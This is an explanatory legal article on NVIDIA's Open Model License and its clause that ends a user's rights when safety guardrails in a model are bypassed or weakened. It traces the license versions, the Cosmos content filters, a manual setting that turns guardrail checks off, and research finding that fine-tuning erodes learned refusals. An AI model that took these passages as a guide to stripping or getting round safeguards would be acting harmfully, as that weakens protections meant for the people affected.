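# The NVIDIA Open Model License and Its Guardrail-Bypass Termination Clause

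## What the license is and which version covers a given model

The NVIDIA Open Model License lets anyone download, use and change certain AI models for free. NVIDIA has issued five dated versions since June 2024. The four versions from January 2025 onward contain a guardrail clause, which automatically ends all of a user's rights under the license if they bypass, disable or weaken a safety guardrail in the model. NVIDIA's newer licenses omit this clause, but their names differ from the old one by only a word or two. NVIDIA also sometimes lists different licenses for the same model on different pages, so it takes some work to find out which terms cover a given download.

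### Open weights and the grant of rights

Training an AI model produces its weights, a large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run the model on their own machine, or train it further on new data (fine-tuning). The developer has no technical means of monitoring or stopping people who have the files, so it can restrict their use only through the license, whereas the operator of a hosted chatbot can close a user's account.

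A downloaded model needs a license because copyright law reserves the rights to copy, adapt and distribute a protected work to its owner. The download includes software and documentation as well as weights, and a company that built a product on these files without permission would be relying on the owner not to object. The license is also a contract. Its current version, dated 24 October 2025, treats any use, copying or modification of the model as acceptance of the terms (NVIDIA, 2025).

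Under that text, users get a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free license to use, copy, modify, sell and distribute the model, including in commercial products. They may make derivative models, such as fine-tuned versions, and they own those models. NVIDIA claims no ownership of outputs, which do not count as derivative models. Users are responsible for outputs and their later use.

The duties are mostly light. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the agreement and a one-line notice naming the license. Use must be consistent with NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms, which are on a separate web page, and the user must indemnify NVIDIA against third parties' claims over that use. The license is "revocable (as stated in Section 2.1)". Under that section, it ends if the user triggers the guardrail clause or sues anyone alleging that the model infringes a copyright or patent.

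### The five versions

NVIDIA dated the first version of the license 14 June 2024. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an information page on the company's Nemotron language models, the license first appeared with Nemotron-4-340B, a model released that month. That version had no guardrail clause. NVIDIA added one on 6 January 2025 with Cosmos, a family of models that generate video for work on robots and other physical machines. The January version appears on the download page for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, a set of content filters that shipped with Cosmos, where the model description repeats the clause as an "Important Note". NVIDIA kept the same wording in April 2025. In September, NVIDIA (2025) added the replacement exception, which spares users who replace a guardrail with a substantially similar one.

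| Version date | Guardrail clause | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2024 | None | First version; a short ethics section encourages users to limit bias and harm, and forbids unlawful uses such as illegal surveillance |
| 6 January 2025 | Added, with no exception | A link to the Trustworthy AI terms replaces the ethics section; products that use Cosmos models must carry the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" |
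| 28 April 2025 | Unchanged | New section 4: components from third parties keep their own licenses |
| 23 September 2025 | Replacement exception added | New category, "Special-Purpose Model", for models competent only in a narrow set of tasks |
| 24 October 2025 | Exception kept; the replacement must be "appropriate for your use case" | "Derivative Models" replaces "Model Derivatives" in the ownership terms |

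On the September text's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, section 2.1 is a list of shortened points that omits the words about the user's own use case. A user who wants to rely on the exception is safer working from the October text.

A later version of the license may not bind someone who downloaded a model under an earlier one. Every version lets NVIDIA update the agreement "to comply with legal and regulatory requirements", after which the user must accept the update or stop using the model. This is narrower than a right to change the terms at will. Someone who downloaded Nemotron-4-340B in the summer of 2024 therefore has a fair argument that the June 2024 text, which has no guardrail clause, still applies, unless NVIDIA could show that a law or regulation called for adding one. The user would need proof of the download date and of the license terms on that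 day. The notice included with redistributed copies doesn't provide this proof because it includes the license's name but no date.

### The licenses that replaced it

NVIDIA (2025) issued a second license, the NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License, dated December 15. It has no guardrail clause, no link to the Trustworthy AI terms and no right for NVIDIA to update the text, and the grant is now "irrevocable". It keeps the indemnity and the litigation trigger, which now also covers suits alleging that an output infringes. Users lose the old license's explicit permission to make, have made, use, sell, offer for sale and import the model, which are terms used in patent licenses. The new grant lists only acts covered by copyright, such as reproducing, adapting and distributing, along with a right to sublicense.

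ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue that software companies can use to sort licenses, lists the October 2025 text (NVIDIA, 2025) under "Proprietary Free" and the December text under "Permissive".

The third license is the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 2 April. Apart from its title and the notice it requires, it matches the Nemotron license almost word for word. The license's web page has "April 2, 2026" at the top and "v. March 9, 2026" at the bottom, while the PDF from NVIDIA (2026) has only the March date in its text.

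On 28 May the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive license for AI models that NVIDIA did not write and that contains no guardrail clause. The foundation announced that NVIDIA would use it for future releases in the Cosmos, Isaac GR00T (robotics), Ising (quantum computing) and Nemotron model families.

Kari Briski, NVIDIA's vice president of generative AI, explained that move as a step toward "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models at scale". The Linux Foundation criticized custom AI licenses with "restrictive usage limitations", but it did not name a license or mention guardrails. None of the reasons in the announcement concerns the guardrail clause. The license texts contain no explanation of why NVIDIA added the clause, softened it after eight months or dropped it three months after that. We can only guess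 whether the company came to think it unworkable, unpopular or just untidy.

### Nemotron 3 Super

The guardrail clause drew the most attention when NVIDIA was already phasing it out. On 11 March 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter language model for AI agents, and described its license as "permissive" in the launch post. VentureBeat identified the license the same day as the Open Model License of October 2025 and warned companies of two "red lines", the guardrail clause and the litigation trigger. The newsletter The Batch described the same two triggers in *Open-Source Speed Demon*. Both outlets wrote that the litigation trigger applies to suits against NVIDIA, but it also applies to suits against any other party.

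By then, NVIDIA already had a license without the guardrail-bypass clause, the Nemotron license. It was three months old and is dated the day NVIDIA launched Nemotron 3 Nano, a smaller model in the same family as Super.

The user __JockY__ soon reported the change on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware. In *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, the user wrote that NVIDIA had replaced the license with the Nemotron one and so removed "the rug-pull clauses". In internet slang, a rug pull is when a promoter abandons a project after others have put money into it. The complaint here is that NVIDIA could take a model away from people who had built on it. The post links to change logs for three variants of the model. Most of the rest is a language model's comparison of the two licenses, under the heading "AI slop". The comparison is right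 about the guardrail clause. The poster's own summary overstates the change by announcing an end to restrictions on attribution, because the Nemotron license still requires users to pass on a copy of the license and keep existing notices.

The model card for Super, the page that documents the model, now lists the Nemotron license but doesn't mention an earlier one or explain the switch (NVIDIA, 2026). The card's "updated" field reads 11 March 2026, the day of release. Either the card had the new license from the first day, while the press was reading the old one elsewhere, or the field does not track edits to the text. The commit history of the three Hugging Face repositories would show when the license changed and which early users accepted which terms. For practical purposes, most of these users can download the weights again and keep a copy of the license that now comes with them.

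### Finding the governing text

The same steps work for any NVIDIA model.

1. Start from the exact repository that holds the files, not from the family name. Read both the license tag in the card's metadata and the sentence about terms in the card itself, and check that they match.
2. Follow the license link. Note the full title of the document and every date on it, at the top and at the bottom.
3. Look for a LICENSE file in the repository and for any agreement on the download page. Either may hold an older text than the link.
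4. Open the repository's history and read the changes to the card and to the LICENSE file, up to the day of the download.
5. If the model derives from another company's model, find that company's terms as well.
6. Save the license text, the card and the commit identifier with the date.

A repository's license can change substantially over time. In one repository, *Fix license mismatch*, by the contributor yufanh-nv, replaced a license that allowed only research and evaluation with the October 2025 Open Model License. The change permitted commercial use and introduced the guardrail clause. However, the twelve new lines contain only a link to NVIDIA's dated PDF and the opening of the agreement, so someone who read only the LICENSE file would not see the clause.

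According to NVIDIA, the repositories for Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra contain no LICENSE file. The model card's metadata points to a web page instead, and whoever runs that page can change the terms without the change appearing in the repository's history. It is therefore advisable to save a copy of the terms.

The licenses' similar names cause the most confusion. The old license, titled "NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement", contains the guardrail clause, but the "NVIDIA Open Model Agreement" does not. The NVIDIA Models Community License, dated 15 April 2025, includes the guardrail wording in a list of things users may not do (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA names three different licenses for Nemotron Parse, a model that reads documents: a "Community Model License" on the hosted page, the Open Model License in the Hugging Face metadata, and the Nemotron license in the text of the same card. At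 least one of these has a guardrail clause and at least one does not. NVIDIA advises users to ask the company before relying on any of them.

Super is still in a similar state. On NGC, NVIDIA's download catalogue, the page for the weights, *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16*, lists the Nemotron license. The page for the container, which packages the model with the software to run it, is *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B* (2026). NVIDIA updated that page on 17 November 2026, eight months after the release, and it still links to the old Open Model License for "any models in this container", in addition to any terms specific to the model. A third page, the *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B* collection, lists both the Open Model Agreement and the Nemotron license. Ollama's *nemotron-3-super*, a compressed copy for home use, comes with a different license, an NVIDIA evaluation license. So a company that downloads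 the weights from Hugging Face has a good case that no guardrail clause applies to it, while one that pulls the container is pointed to a license with that clause. The container page's wording could mean that both sets of terms apply at once, and a cautious lawyer would read it that way.

### Which models are under which text

On its *LLM Info* page, last updated in August 2026, NVIDIA lists only Nemotron 3 Ultra and the 3.5 models under OpenMDW-1.1 and notes that it did not relicense Nano and Super. Its open-source site gives only one license per model family, and lists OpenMDW 1.1 for Nemotron 3. The table below follows the more detailed *LLM Info* page for Nemotron because the model card for Super agrees with it, and follows the open-source site for the other current families.

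| Model | License | Guardrail clause |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License | No, apart from the link on Super's container page |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra; Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and ASR | OpenMDW-1.1 | No |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | OpenMDW-1.1 plus Google's Gemma terms | No, but Gemma's Prohibited Use Policy applies |
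| Nemotron Parse | Three different names | Unclear |
| Cosmos 3, Alpamayo, Ising | OpenMDW-1.1 | No |
| Isaac GR00T, BioNeMo, Earth-2 | NVIDIA Open Model License and Apache 2.0 | Yes, wherever the first applies |
| Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail | NVIDIA Open Model License, 6 January 2025 text | Yes, without the replacement exception |

The guardrail clause is most likely to matter today in robotics (Isaac GR00T), biology (BioNeMo) and weather forecasting (Earth-2). NVIDIA lists these families under both the NVIDIA Open Model License and Apache 2.0, a standard permissive license. Only an individual model's card, not the family entry, can show which license covers which files. The license link on the card also matters, because NVIDIA's web page for the Open Model License still had the October 2025 text in August 2026. If NVIDIA keeps to its May announcement, future releases of Isaac GR00T should move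 to OpenMDW-1.1. The announcement did not include BioNeMo or Earth-2.

Older models stay under their existing version of the license unless NVIDIA edits their pages. In August 2026, the download page for the Cosmos filters still had the January 2025 agreement, so anyone who clicked "agree" that month accepted the guardrail-bypass clause in its strictest form, although NVIDIA had softened it almost a year earlier. The OSAI Index (2025), an academic index of how open AI models are, listed the Open Model License for one of the Llama-based Nemotron models of 2025 and noted that the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licenses, had not approved the license.

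Nemotron 4 has no license yet. NVIDIA announced in March 2026 that the family would build on a base model developed with the French company Mistral AI, but had not released it by August. The May announcement covers future Nemotron releases, so the license will probably be OpenMDW-1.1. The base model's terms may also apply, as they do for Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which is fine-tuned from Google's Gemma and carries Google's terms.

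## Judging whether a change to a model ends the license

After confirming that the October 2025 text covers a model, a user can check a planned change against the guardrail clause. The wording suggests checking, in order, what the change does, what kind of mechanism it affects, whether that mechanism is part of the model, whether a replacement takes its place, and what the user loses. The license defines few of these terms, so the answer is clear for only some changes, and ordinary fine-tuning is not one of them.

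### The act

Under the October text, users lose their rights if they "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a guardrail. People normally bypass, disable or circumvent something on purpose, but they can reduce its efficacy by accident. The clause does not require intent, knowledge or harm. Switching off a filter counts as disabling it, even if a team does so for only an afternoon and publishes nothing.

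A user can arguably circumvent a guardrail without changing the model's files, by wording a request so that the model answers when it would normally refuse.

The Hugging Face acceptance form for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-8B*, a model that interprets video for robots, uses the shortened September 2025 text, which covers only users who "bypass or disable" a guardrail. The model card below the form has the full list of acts. Someone who accepted the short text could argue that accidentally weakening a guardrail does not end the license, but the card and the license it links to both support the opposite reading.

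### The kinds of mechanism

"Guardrail" is the license's collective name for six kinds of mechanism:

- technical limitations
- safety guardrails and their hyperparameters (adjustable settings)
- encryption
- security
- digital rights management, meaning locks against copying or unauthorized use
- authentication, meaning checks on who the user is

Of the mechanisms the clause covers, only the safety guardrails clearly concern harmful content. A user who breaks copy protection for convenience risks losing the license, just as one who removes a filter for violent video does.

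"Technical limitation" is the vaguest of the six terms. Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, has a default limit of 256,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time because longer inputs need more memory, but NVIDIA tells users in the model card that they can raise it to a million. Read literally, the clause would end the license of anyone who did. NVIDIA's cards also use the heading "Technical Limitations" for a model's weaknesses, such as trouble with fast camera movements, and the clause can hardly forbid users to fix those. A more sensible reading takes the term's meaning from its neighbors in the list, so that it covers only barriers NVIDIA added to restrict use, though the license has no definition that confirms this.

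### "Contained in the Model"

The mechanism must be "contained in the Model". The license defines "Model" to include software, configuration files and documentation as well as weights, if NVIDIA shared them under the agreement. A filter program that comes with the weights or a threshold in a configuration file can therefore count. A filter that runs only on NVIDIA's servers or that the user wrote does not.

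The clause mentions guardrails in the model but not in derivative models, although the sentence before it names both. NVIDIA's Community Model License (NVIDIA, 2025) is broader and protects guardrails in "NVIDIA Models or Derivative Models". The narrower wording helps a person who downloads a derivative after someone else has removed a safeguard from it, because the person downloading it has not bypassed anything. It also helps a company that adds a filter to its own derivative and later removes it.

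### The Cosmos guardrails

The clause is easiest to apply to the Cosmos video models. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), the technical paper on the models, describes a two-stage guardrail system that checks the user's prompt before the model generates a video and checks the video afterwards.

| Component | Stage | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword blocklist | Prompt | Reduces each word to its root form and rejects the whole prompt if it finds a match on a list |
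| Aegis prompt filter | Prompt | A language model that looks for 13 categories of risk, such as violence and criminal planning |
| Video safety classifier | Video | Labels the frames of a generated video as safe or unsafe |
| Face blur filter | Video | Detects faces and pixelates any region larger than 20 by 20 pixels |

NVIDIA's catalogue lists all four components of the filters, but the Hugging Face page omits Aegis, so a user who plans to replace a filter should check which ones came with the download. In NVIDIA's example, the prompt check allows a video of a dog playing with a ball and blocks one of "a man wearing only socks".

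The face filter does more than block offensive content. According to the system card for NVIDIA's *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b*, a later Cosmos model, NVIDIA blurs faces to make the output suitable for robotics and self-driving work, and the blurring also reduces bias by age, gender and race. The filter's size threshold is a good example of a "safety guardrail hyperparameter". Raising it from 20 pixels to 200 would leave the filter running but let most faces through unblurred.

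NVIDIA distributes these filters as a separate download that "ships with" Cosmos 1.0. This gives users only a weak argument that the filters are not contained in the video model, because the definition of "Model" covers software and the filters' page repeats the guardrail clause as a warning.

NVIDIA's *Model Reference*, a manual for the later Cosmos-Predict2 models, documents a setting that turns off guardrail checks and includes it in a sample command. A user who followed the manual could reasonably claim that NVIDIA had agreed to the change. However, section 2.4 of the license rules out any further rights "by implication, estoppel or otherwise" (estoppel stops a party from going back on something that others relied on). Written permission from NVIDIA would be much safer than relying on the manual.

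### Refusals learned in training

A language model's guardrail may be a learned tendency to refuse harmful requests rather than a separate filter that someone could remove. The developer trains the model on examples of such requests and suitable replies, and the resulting tendency is spread through the weights along with everything else the model has learned. NVIDIA lists synthetic safety data among the training material for Nemotron 3 Nano. The model is now under the Nemotron license, but the launch post, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano*, listed the Open Model License, so some early users may have accepted the October 2025 version of that license.

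There is a good case that learned refusals are guardrails "contained in the Model". The definition of "Model" includes "learnt weights", and researchers commonly call learned refusals guardrails. For example, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) refers to refusals learned in training as safety guardrails. In its card for Nemotron 3 Nano on Microsoft's Azure service, NVIDIA advises against circumventing "any provided safety guardrails contained in the Model" without a similar replacement. NVIDIA evidently thought that wording suitable for a language model, although it may be standard text that the company puts on many cards.

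The argument against counting a model's tendency to refuse as a guardrail relies on the rest of the license. The other items in the list are mostly distinct mechanisms that someone can find and switch off, whereas a tendency to refuse has no clear boundary. And if any drop in refusals ended the license, the permission to make derivative models would be of little use, because users could not know before fine-tuning whether the permission applied.

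Deliberately removing a model's refusals probably falls under the clause. Accidentally weakening them is much less certain to, even though "reduce the efficacy of" covers it if read literally.

### The replacement exception

Under the October text, a user who bypasses a guardrail keeps the license if they have "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The substitute must be both substantially similar and appropriate for the use case, but the license doesn't explain what either requirement means.

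Two safeguards can be similar in how they work or in what they achieve. A filter that covers each face with a gray box works differently from NVIDIA's, which pixelates faces, but it hides the same ones. A filter that pixelates only very large faces uses NVIDIA's method but misses most of what the original caught. Results seem the better test, since a user who wants a replacement usually wants a different method. However, the license gives no required success rate or benchmark.

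The license also does not specify who decides whether a replacement guardrail is appropriate. Section 6 makes users "solely responsible" for judging whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute the model, which lends some support to relying on the user's judgment about the replacement. But section 6 is a warranty disclaimer meant to put the risk on the user, and it does not make the user's judgment binding on NVIDIA.

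The two requirements can also conflict. A hospital that generates videos of patients' expressions may need visible faces, and may decide that strictly limiting who can watch is the right protection. That might be appropriate, but it is not very similar to blurring faces. As the exception is worded, the replacement has to meet both requirements. It should also be running before the old guardrail is removed, because the exception has no grace period.

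Some NVIDIA pages still have the older wording, which lacks the exception. The system card for cosmos-transfer2.5-2b still had it in November 2026, more than a year after the change, and the page for *Cosmos-Predict1* still has it. If such a page links to the current license, the user has a good argument that the full agreement prevails over the page's summary. That argument is much weaker if the user accepted the complete January 2025 text, as on the download page for the Cosmos filters. A user who finds conflicting wordings should keep the original guardrail or ask NVIDIA which wording applies.

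### What the user loses

Under the clause, "your rights under this Agreement will automatically terminate". The lawsuit clause beside it ends only the licenses "for that Model or Derivative Model". If this difference is read broadly, a company that removed a Cosmos filter would also lose its rights to every other model it uses under the same agreement, such as Isaac GR00T or BioNeMo. The license's opening supports this reading because it refers to the "Models" NVIDIA provides, in the plural.

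The narrower reading is that each download creates its own agreement. Users often accept the terms separately on each model's page, so "this Agreement" could refer only to the agreement for the model they changed. This reading is reasonable, but a company that depends on several NVIDIA models should plan for the broader one.

The license also treats a corporate group as one user. Its definition of "Legal Entity" includes every company that controls the one that acted or shares an owner with it. A parent company could therefore lose the right to use a model because of something a small research subsidiary did.

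Termination requires no notice, and the user gets no time to correct the problem. Unlike the lawsuit clause, the guardrail clause does not specify a date on which rights end. A firm might weaken a safeguard in March, notice in October, and find that it had been selling a product without a license for seven months. No term in the text restores the license if the firm switches the guardrail back on. The text does not forbid the firm from downloading the model again and accepting the agreement anew, but this would not cover the months it spent without a license.

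Unlike the Open Model License, the Community Model License requires users to destroy all copies after termination and to certify on request that they have done so. A court might hesitate to enforce such an abrupt termination, but users cannot count on that when planning a change.

### Four cases

The table gives the likely result of four changes under the January and October 2025 texts. The refusal rates in the third case are invented.

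| Change | January 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A robotics team drops face blurring | Rights end | Rights end |
| The team substitutes its own blurring | Rights end | Rights continue if the new filter is similar enough |
| A firm fine-tunes a language model on harmless data, and its refusal rate falls from 96% to 81% | Unclear; rights end on a literal reading | Unclear, but a replacement safeguard would help |
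| A laboratory removes safeguards to study them | Rights end | Rights probably end |

Suppose the robotics team makes videos of a warehouse to train a robot that must notice where people are looking. Pixelated faces are useless for this, so the team turns the filter off. Neither text makes an exception for a good reason. In the October text, "appropriate" describes the replacement guardrail, and the team has none, so it can't rely on the argument that visible faces are appropriate for its use case. If the team also starts from footage of real people, it has to consider NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* (2024), which prohibits collecting or processing biometric information without consent where the law requires consent.

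The team could instead replace each face with a plain mannequin face that looks in the same direction. This doesn't help under the January text, even if the new filter catches more faces than NVIDIA's, because the team has still disabled the original. The team has a strong argument under the October text, because the mannequin hides a person's identity, age and race, as pixelation does, and suits the robot's task better. The team could test the claim by running both filters on the same clips and counting the faces each one misses. A filter that misses far more faces than NVIDIA's would be hard to defend as "substantially similar".

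The fine-tuning case is harder because the firm never meant to change a safeguard. Suppose it trains a model on insurance claims, and the model then refuses 81 of 100 harmful requests, down from 96. Refusals have fallen by about a sixth, but the number of harmful requests the model does not refuse has risen nearly fivefold, from 4 to 19. Such accidents are common. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to fulfill harmful requests. However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that while safety declined in several medical fine-tunes, it improved in another.

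The firm's best defense is that the license allows derivative models and that the firm left the original model intact. The guardrail "contained in the Model" still works in the original, and the clause does not mention guardrails in derivatives. But if that argument always succeeded, anyone could strip the refusals from a copy of the weights and keep the license, so a court might well reject it. Under the October text, the firm can also train the refusals back in or put a filter around the model, then test whether the whole system refuses about as often as the original did. It should do this before release. It is unclear from the text whether a repair made after the fine-tuning comes too late.

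The laboratory is removing the safeguard on purpose, perhaps to learn how easily others could do the same or what the model can do without its refusals. Neither the license nor the Trustworthy AI terms exempt safety research. Under the October text, the laboratory could keep the altered model on an isolated machine, restrict access to a few named researchers, and argue that these controls are its replacement guardrail. The definition of "Guardrail" does include security and authentication mechanisms, but these controls are not obviously similar to the refusals they would replace, so the laboratory would risk losing its license. It would do better to study a model whose license has no guardrail clause, or to ask NVIDIA for a custom license through the contact address on its Cosmos pages.

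### Records to keep

A user who relies on the replacement exception may have to defend that decision long afterward, perhaps to a customer or an investor rather than NVIDIA. The saved copy of the license and model card should go in the same file as the evidence about the change.

- **Safety tests from before and after the change.** Use the same prompts and settings both times, and repeat the tests. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, the harmfulness score of a fine-tuned model could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training. A single before-and-after comparison could therefore make a change look much better or worse than it is. For a video model, the prompts should include harmless ones, because NVIDIA's own testers also check whether these produce unsafe videos by accident.
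- **The names and versions of the benchmark and the scoring tool, with a sample of the model's replies.** Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that conclusions about fine-tuning could change with either choice. Their automatic judge also marked many incoherent replies as unsafe. Someone should read the sample to see whether the model has become more harmful or merely worse at answering.
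- **The reasons for the replacement.** Write down what the original guardrail did, why it did not suit the use case, what replaced it and how the two compared in tests. Include the dates on which the old one stopped and the new one started, and the name of the person who approved the switch. A note from the time of the change will be more convincing than an explanation written after a complaint.

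## How the clause compares with Llama, OpenRAIL, Apache and OpenMDW terms

Few open-weight licenses restrict what users do to a model's safeguards. The table compares the October 2025 Open Model License and NVIDIA's stricter Community Model License with four others:

- the license for Llama 4, a family of Meta models
- OpenRAIL-M, which lists forbidden uses, in the version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022
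- the permissive licenses Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW-1.1

Flow-down is a duty to pass license restrictions on to everyone who receives the model or a derivative.

| License | Restricts purposes? | Protects safeguards? | What ends it | Notice or time to cure? | Flow-down | Can the licensor change it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Open Model License, October 2025 | Yes, through the Trustworthy AI terms | Yes, with the replacement exception | Guardrail bypass; a copyright or patent suit over the model | No | Copy of the license with the original model | Yes, to comply with law or regulation |
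| NVIDIA Community Model License | Yes | Yes, with no exception | Any breach; any legal proceeding against NVIDIA over the models | No | Copy of the license with the model and derivatives | No update clause, but it links to the Trustworthy AI terms |
| Llama 4 | Yes, a long list | Yes, against intentional circumvention | Meta's decision after a breach; a suit over the model or its outputs | No | Copy of the license with the model and derivatives | No update clause, but the use policy is a web page |
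| OpenRAIL-M | Yes, a list | No | A patent suit, which ends patent rights only | No | Restrictions must go into every later agreement | Not the terms |
| Apache 2.0 | No | No | A patent suit, which ends patent rights only | No | Copy of the license and notices | No |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | No | No | A patent or copyright suit over the model, unless defensive | No | Copy of the license and notices | No |

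### Purposes and modifications

OpenRAIL-M restricts the purposes a model can be used for, while NVIDIA's clause restricts bypassing the model's guardrails. Both are meant to prevent harm, but a user can violate one without violating the other.

OpenRAIL-M forbids using the model to break the law, exploit minors, harass or defame people, or spread false information in order to harm someone. It also forbids some uses that may be lawful, such as giving medical advice or predicting for the police whether a person will commit a crime. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include these restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement and tell recipients about them. The restrictions, including the ban on medical advice, therefore still apply after any number of fine-tunes.

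Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocks images it classifies as sexual. A user who deletes the filter and makes pictures of mountains does not violate OpenRAIL-M. Under NVIDIA's October 2025 text, deleting a similar filter without replacing it ends the license, whatever the pictures show. A user who writes defamatory posts with an unaltered model violates OpenRAIL-M but not the guardrail clause.

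To stay compliant, a company can check for guardrail changes when it modifies a model, but it must watch for forbidden purposes as long as people use the product. However, a company can weaken a model's refusals by accident, whereas it usually knows what it is using the model for.

NVIDIA's flow-down requirement is also much weaker than OpenRAIL-M's. Section 3 of the October text lets people offer a derivative model under "additional or different license terms", as long as their own handling of the original complies with the license. They don't have to include the guardrail clause in those terms. The recipient may still be bound by NVIDIA's license, though, because section 2.1 makes derivative models subject to its conditions.

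### The Trustworthy AI terms

The Open Model License restricts purposes only through its link to the Trustworthy AI terms. These encourage developers to meet their industry's legal and ethical standards, reduce bias and harm, and tell users about a product's limitations. Their prohibitions cover uses that are already unlawful, such as illegal surveillance and harassment. This makes them much narrower than OpenRAIL-M's list, and a company that obeys the law should have little trouble with them.

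The link is a bigger concern than the page's current contents. NVIDIA gives the page's address in the license but no date or version, so it could add a prohibition there without issuing a new license. A user could reasonably object that the license allows updates only for legal and regulatory reasons, and that changing a linked page should not get around this limit. But anyone relying on this objection should save a copy of the terms along with the license.

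### Llama 4 and Meta's newer models

Meta releases its Llama models under a community license and an acceptable use policy. Anyone who uses Llama 4 agrees to the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which gives a web address for the most recent copy. Most of the policy lists forbidden purposes, such as violence, weapons development and fraud.

The list also contains the closest parallel to NVIDIA's clause. Users may not intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures, or enable functions that Meta has disabled. This ban differs from the guardrail clause in three ways that matter to someone modifying a model:

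- **Intent.** Meta's ban covers only intentional acts. A firm whose model refuses fewer harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning has a good defense under Meta's policy and an uncertain one under NVIDIA's license.
- **Replacement.** Meta makes no exception for a substitute safeguard. A team that swaps one filter for a better one may keep its rights under NVIDIA's October text and still break Meta's policy.
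- **Termination.** A breach allows Meta to end the license, after which the user must delete the model. NVIDIA's license ends by itself.

Meta's ban appears in a list of things that people must not use Llama 4 *to do*, so a user could argue that it covers attacks carried out with the model but not changes to the model. The ban on removing safety measures makes that reading difficult, and a careful user would assume that the ban covers both.

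Other Llama 4 terms will affect more companies than the safeguard ban. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs a separate license from Meta. Products that use Llama 4 must display "Built with Llama", and any distributed model trained with Llama or its outputs must have a name that starts with "Llama". The policy also denies people and companies based in the European Union the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which take images as well as text, but they may still use products that others build on these models.

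Meta no longer uses Llama terms for its newest models. It announced its latest large open-weight release on 15 October 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model comes under a new Muse Model License "with limited commercial terms", which let "many developers" use it for free. The announcement does not define those terms or mention altering safeguards, although it describes extra safety training for the open version. Chen (2026) noted the conditions in the headline *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Another Meta model, Muse Glimmer, is under Apache 2.0, according to the hosting company Baseten. Developers therefore have to check each Meta model's license, as they do with NVIDIA's models.

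### NVIDIA's Community Model License

The NVIDIA Community Model License is much stricter overall than the Open Model License. Its guardrail ban also covers derivatives and makes no exception for replacements, so a user who substitutes a better filter still violates it. The license ends automatically and "without notice" if the user breaks any term, so leaving a required notice out of a modified file ends it just as disabling a safeguard does.

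The commercial terms are also far from those of an open license. To use a downloaded model in production, users generally need NVIDIA's own runtime software, which comes with a paid subscription. Some models are exempt on personal computers with NVIDIA's RTX graphics cards, and some are exempt when they run inside an application on a user's own device. Users need NVIDIA's written permission, which can be an email, to develop or improve other AI models with the model or its outputs.

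Suppose a startup uses an NVIDIA model to write 50,000 practice questions and trains its own small model on them. The Open Model License generally allows this, but the Community Model License requires NVIDIA's permission. The Community license also counts a model trained on synthetic data to perform like NVIDIA's as a derivative, so the guardrail ban could apply to the startup's model.

### Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW-1.1

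Apache 2.0 lets people use and modify the licensed work for any purpose. Those who redistribute it must include the license, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent license for that work but keeps the copyright license. Removing a model's refusals breaks none of these terms.

Apache was written for software, and some model developers find it an awkward fit. Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* gives this as one reason for the company's switch. It says Apache "cleanly covers code", but a model release also includes weights, configuration files and sometimes data. OpenMDW-1.1 covers all of these and permits users "to deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. People who pass the materials on need only keep the license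 and the relevant notices, and the license puts no restrictions on outputs.

Mike Dolan submitted the license to the Open Source Initiative on behalf of the Linux Foundation on 13 August (Dolan 2026, *For Approval*). The main dispute in the review was over its litigation term. Anyone who sues claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright loses all rights under the license, unless they are responding to a suit the other side filed first.

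Dolan wrote in a follow-up message that NVIDIA's Open Model License "was the inspiration behind the change" to this term from version 1.0, which covered only patent suits. So NVIDIA's newer releases drop the guardrail clause but keep a version of the litigation trigger that accompanied it. The new trigger is milder because, unlike the old one, it doesn't end the license when a user brings a counterclaim in self-defense. It is also narrower than the triggers in the Llama and Nemotron licenses, which cover claims that a model's outputs infringe.

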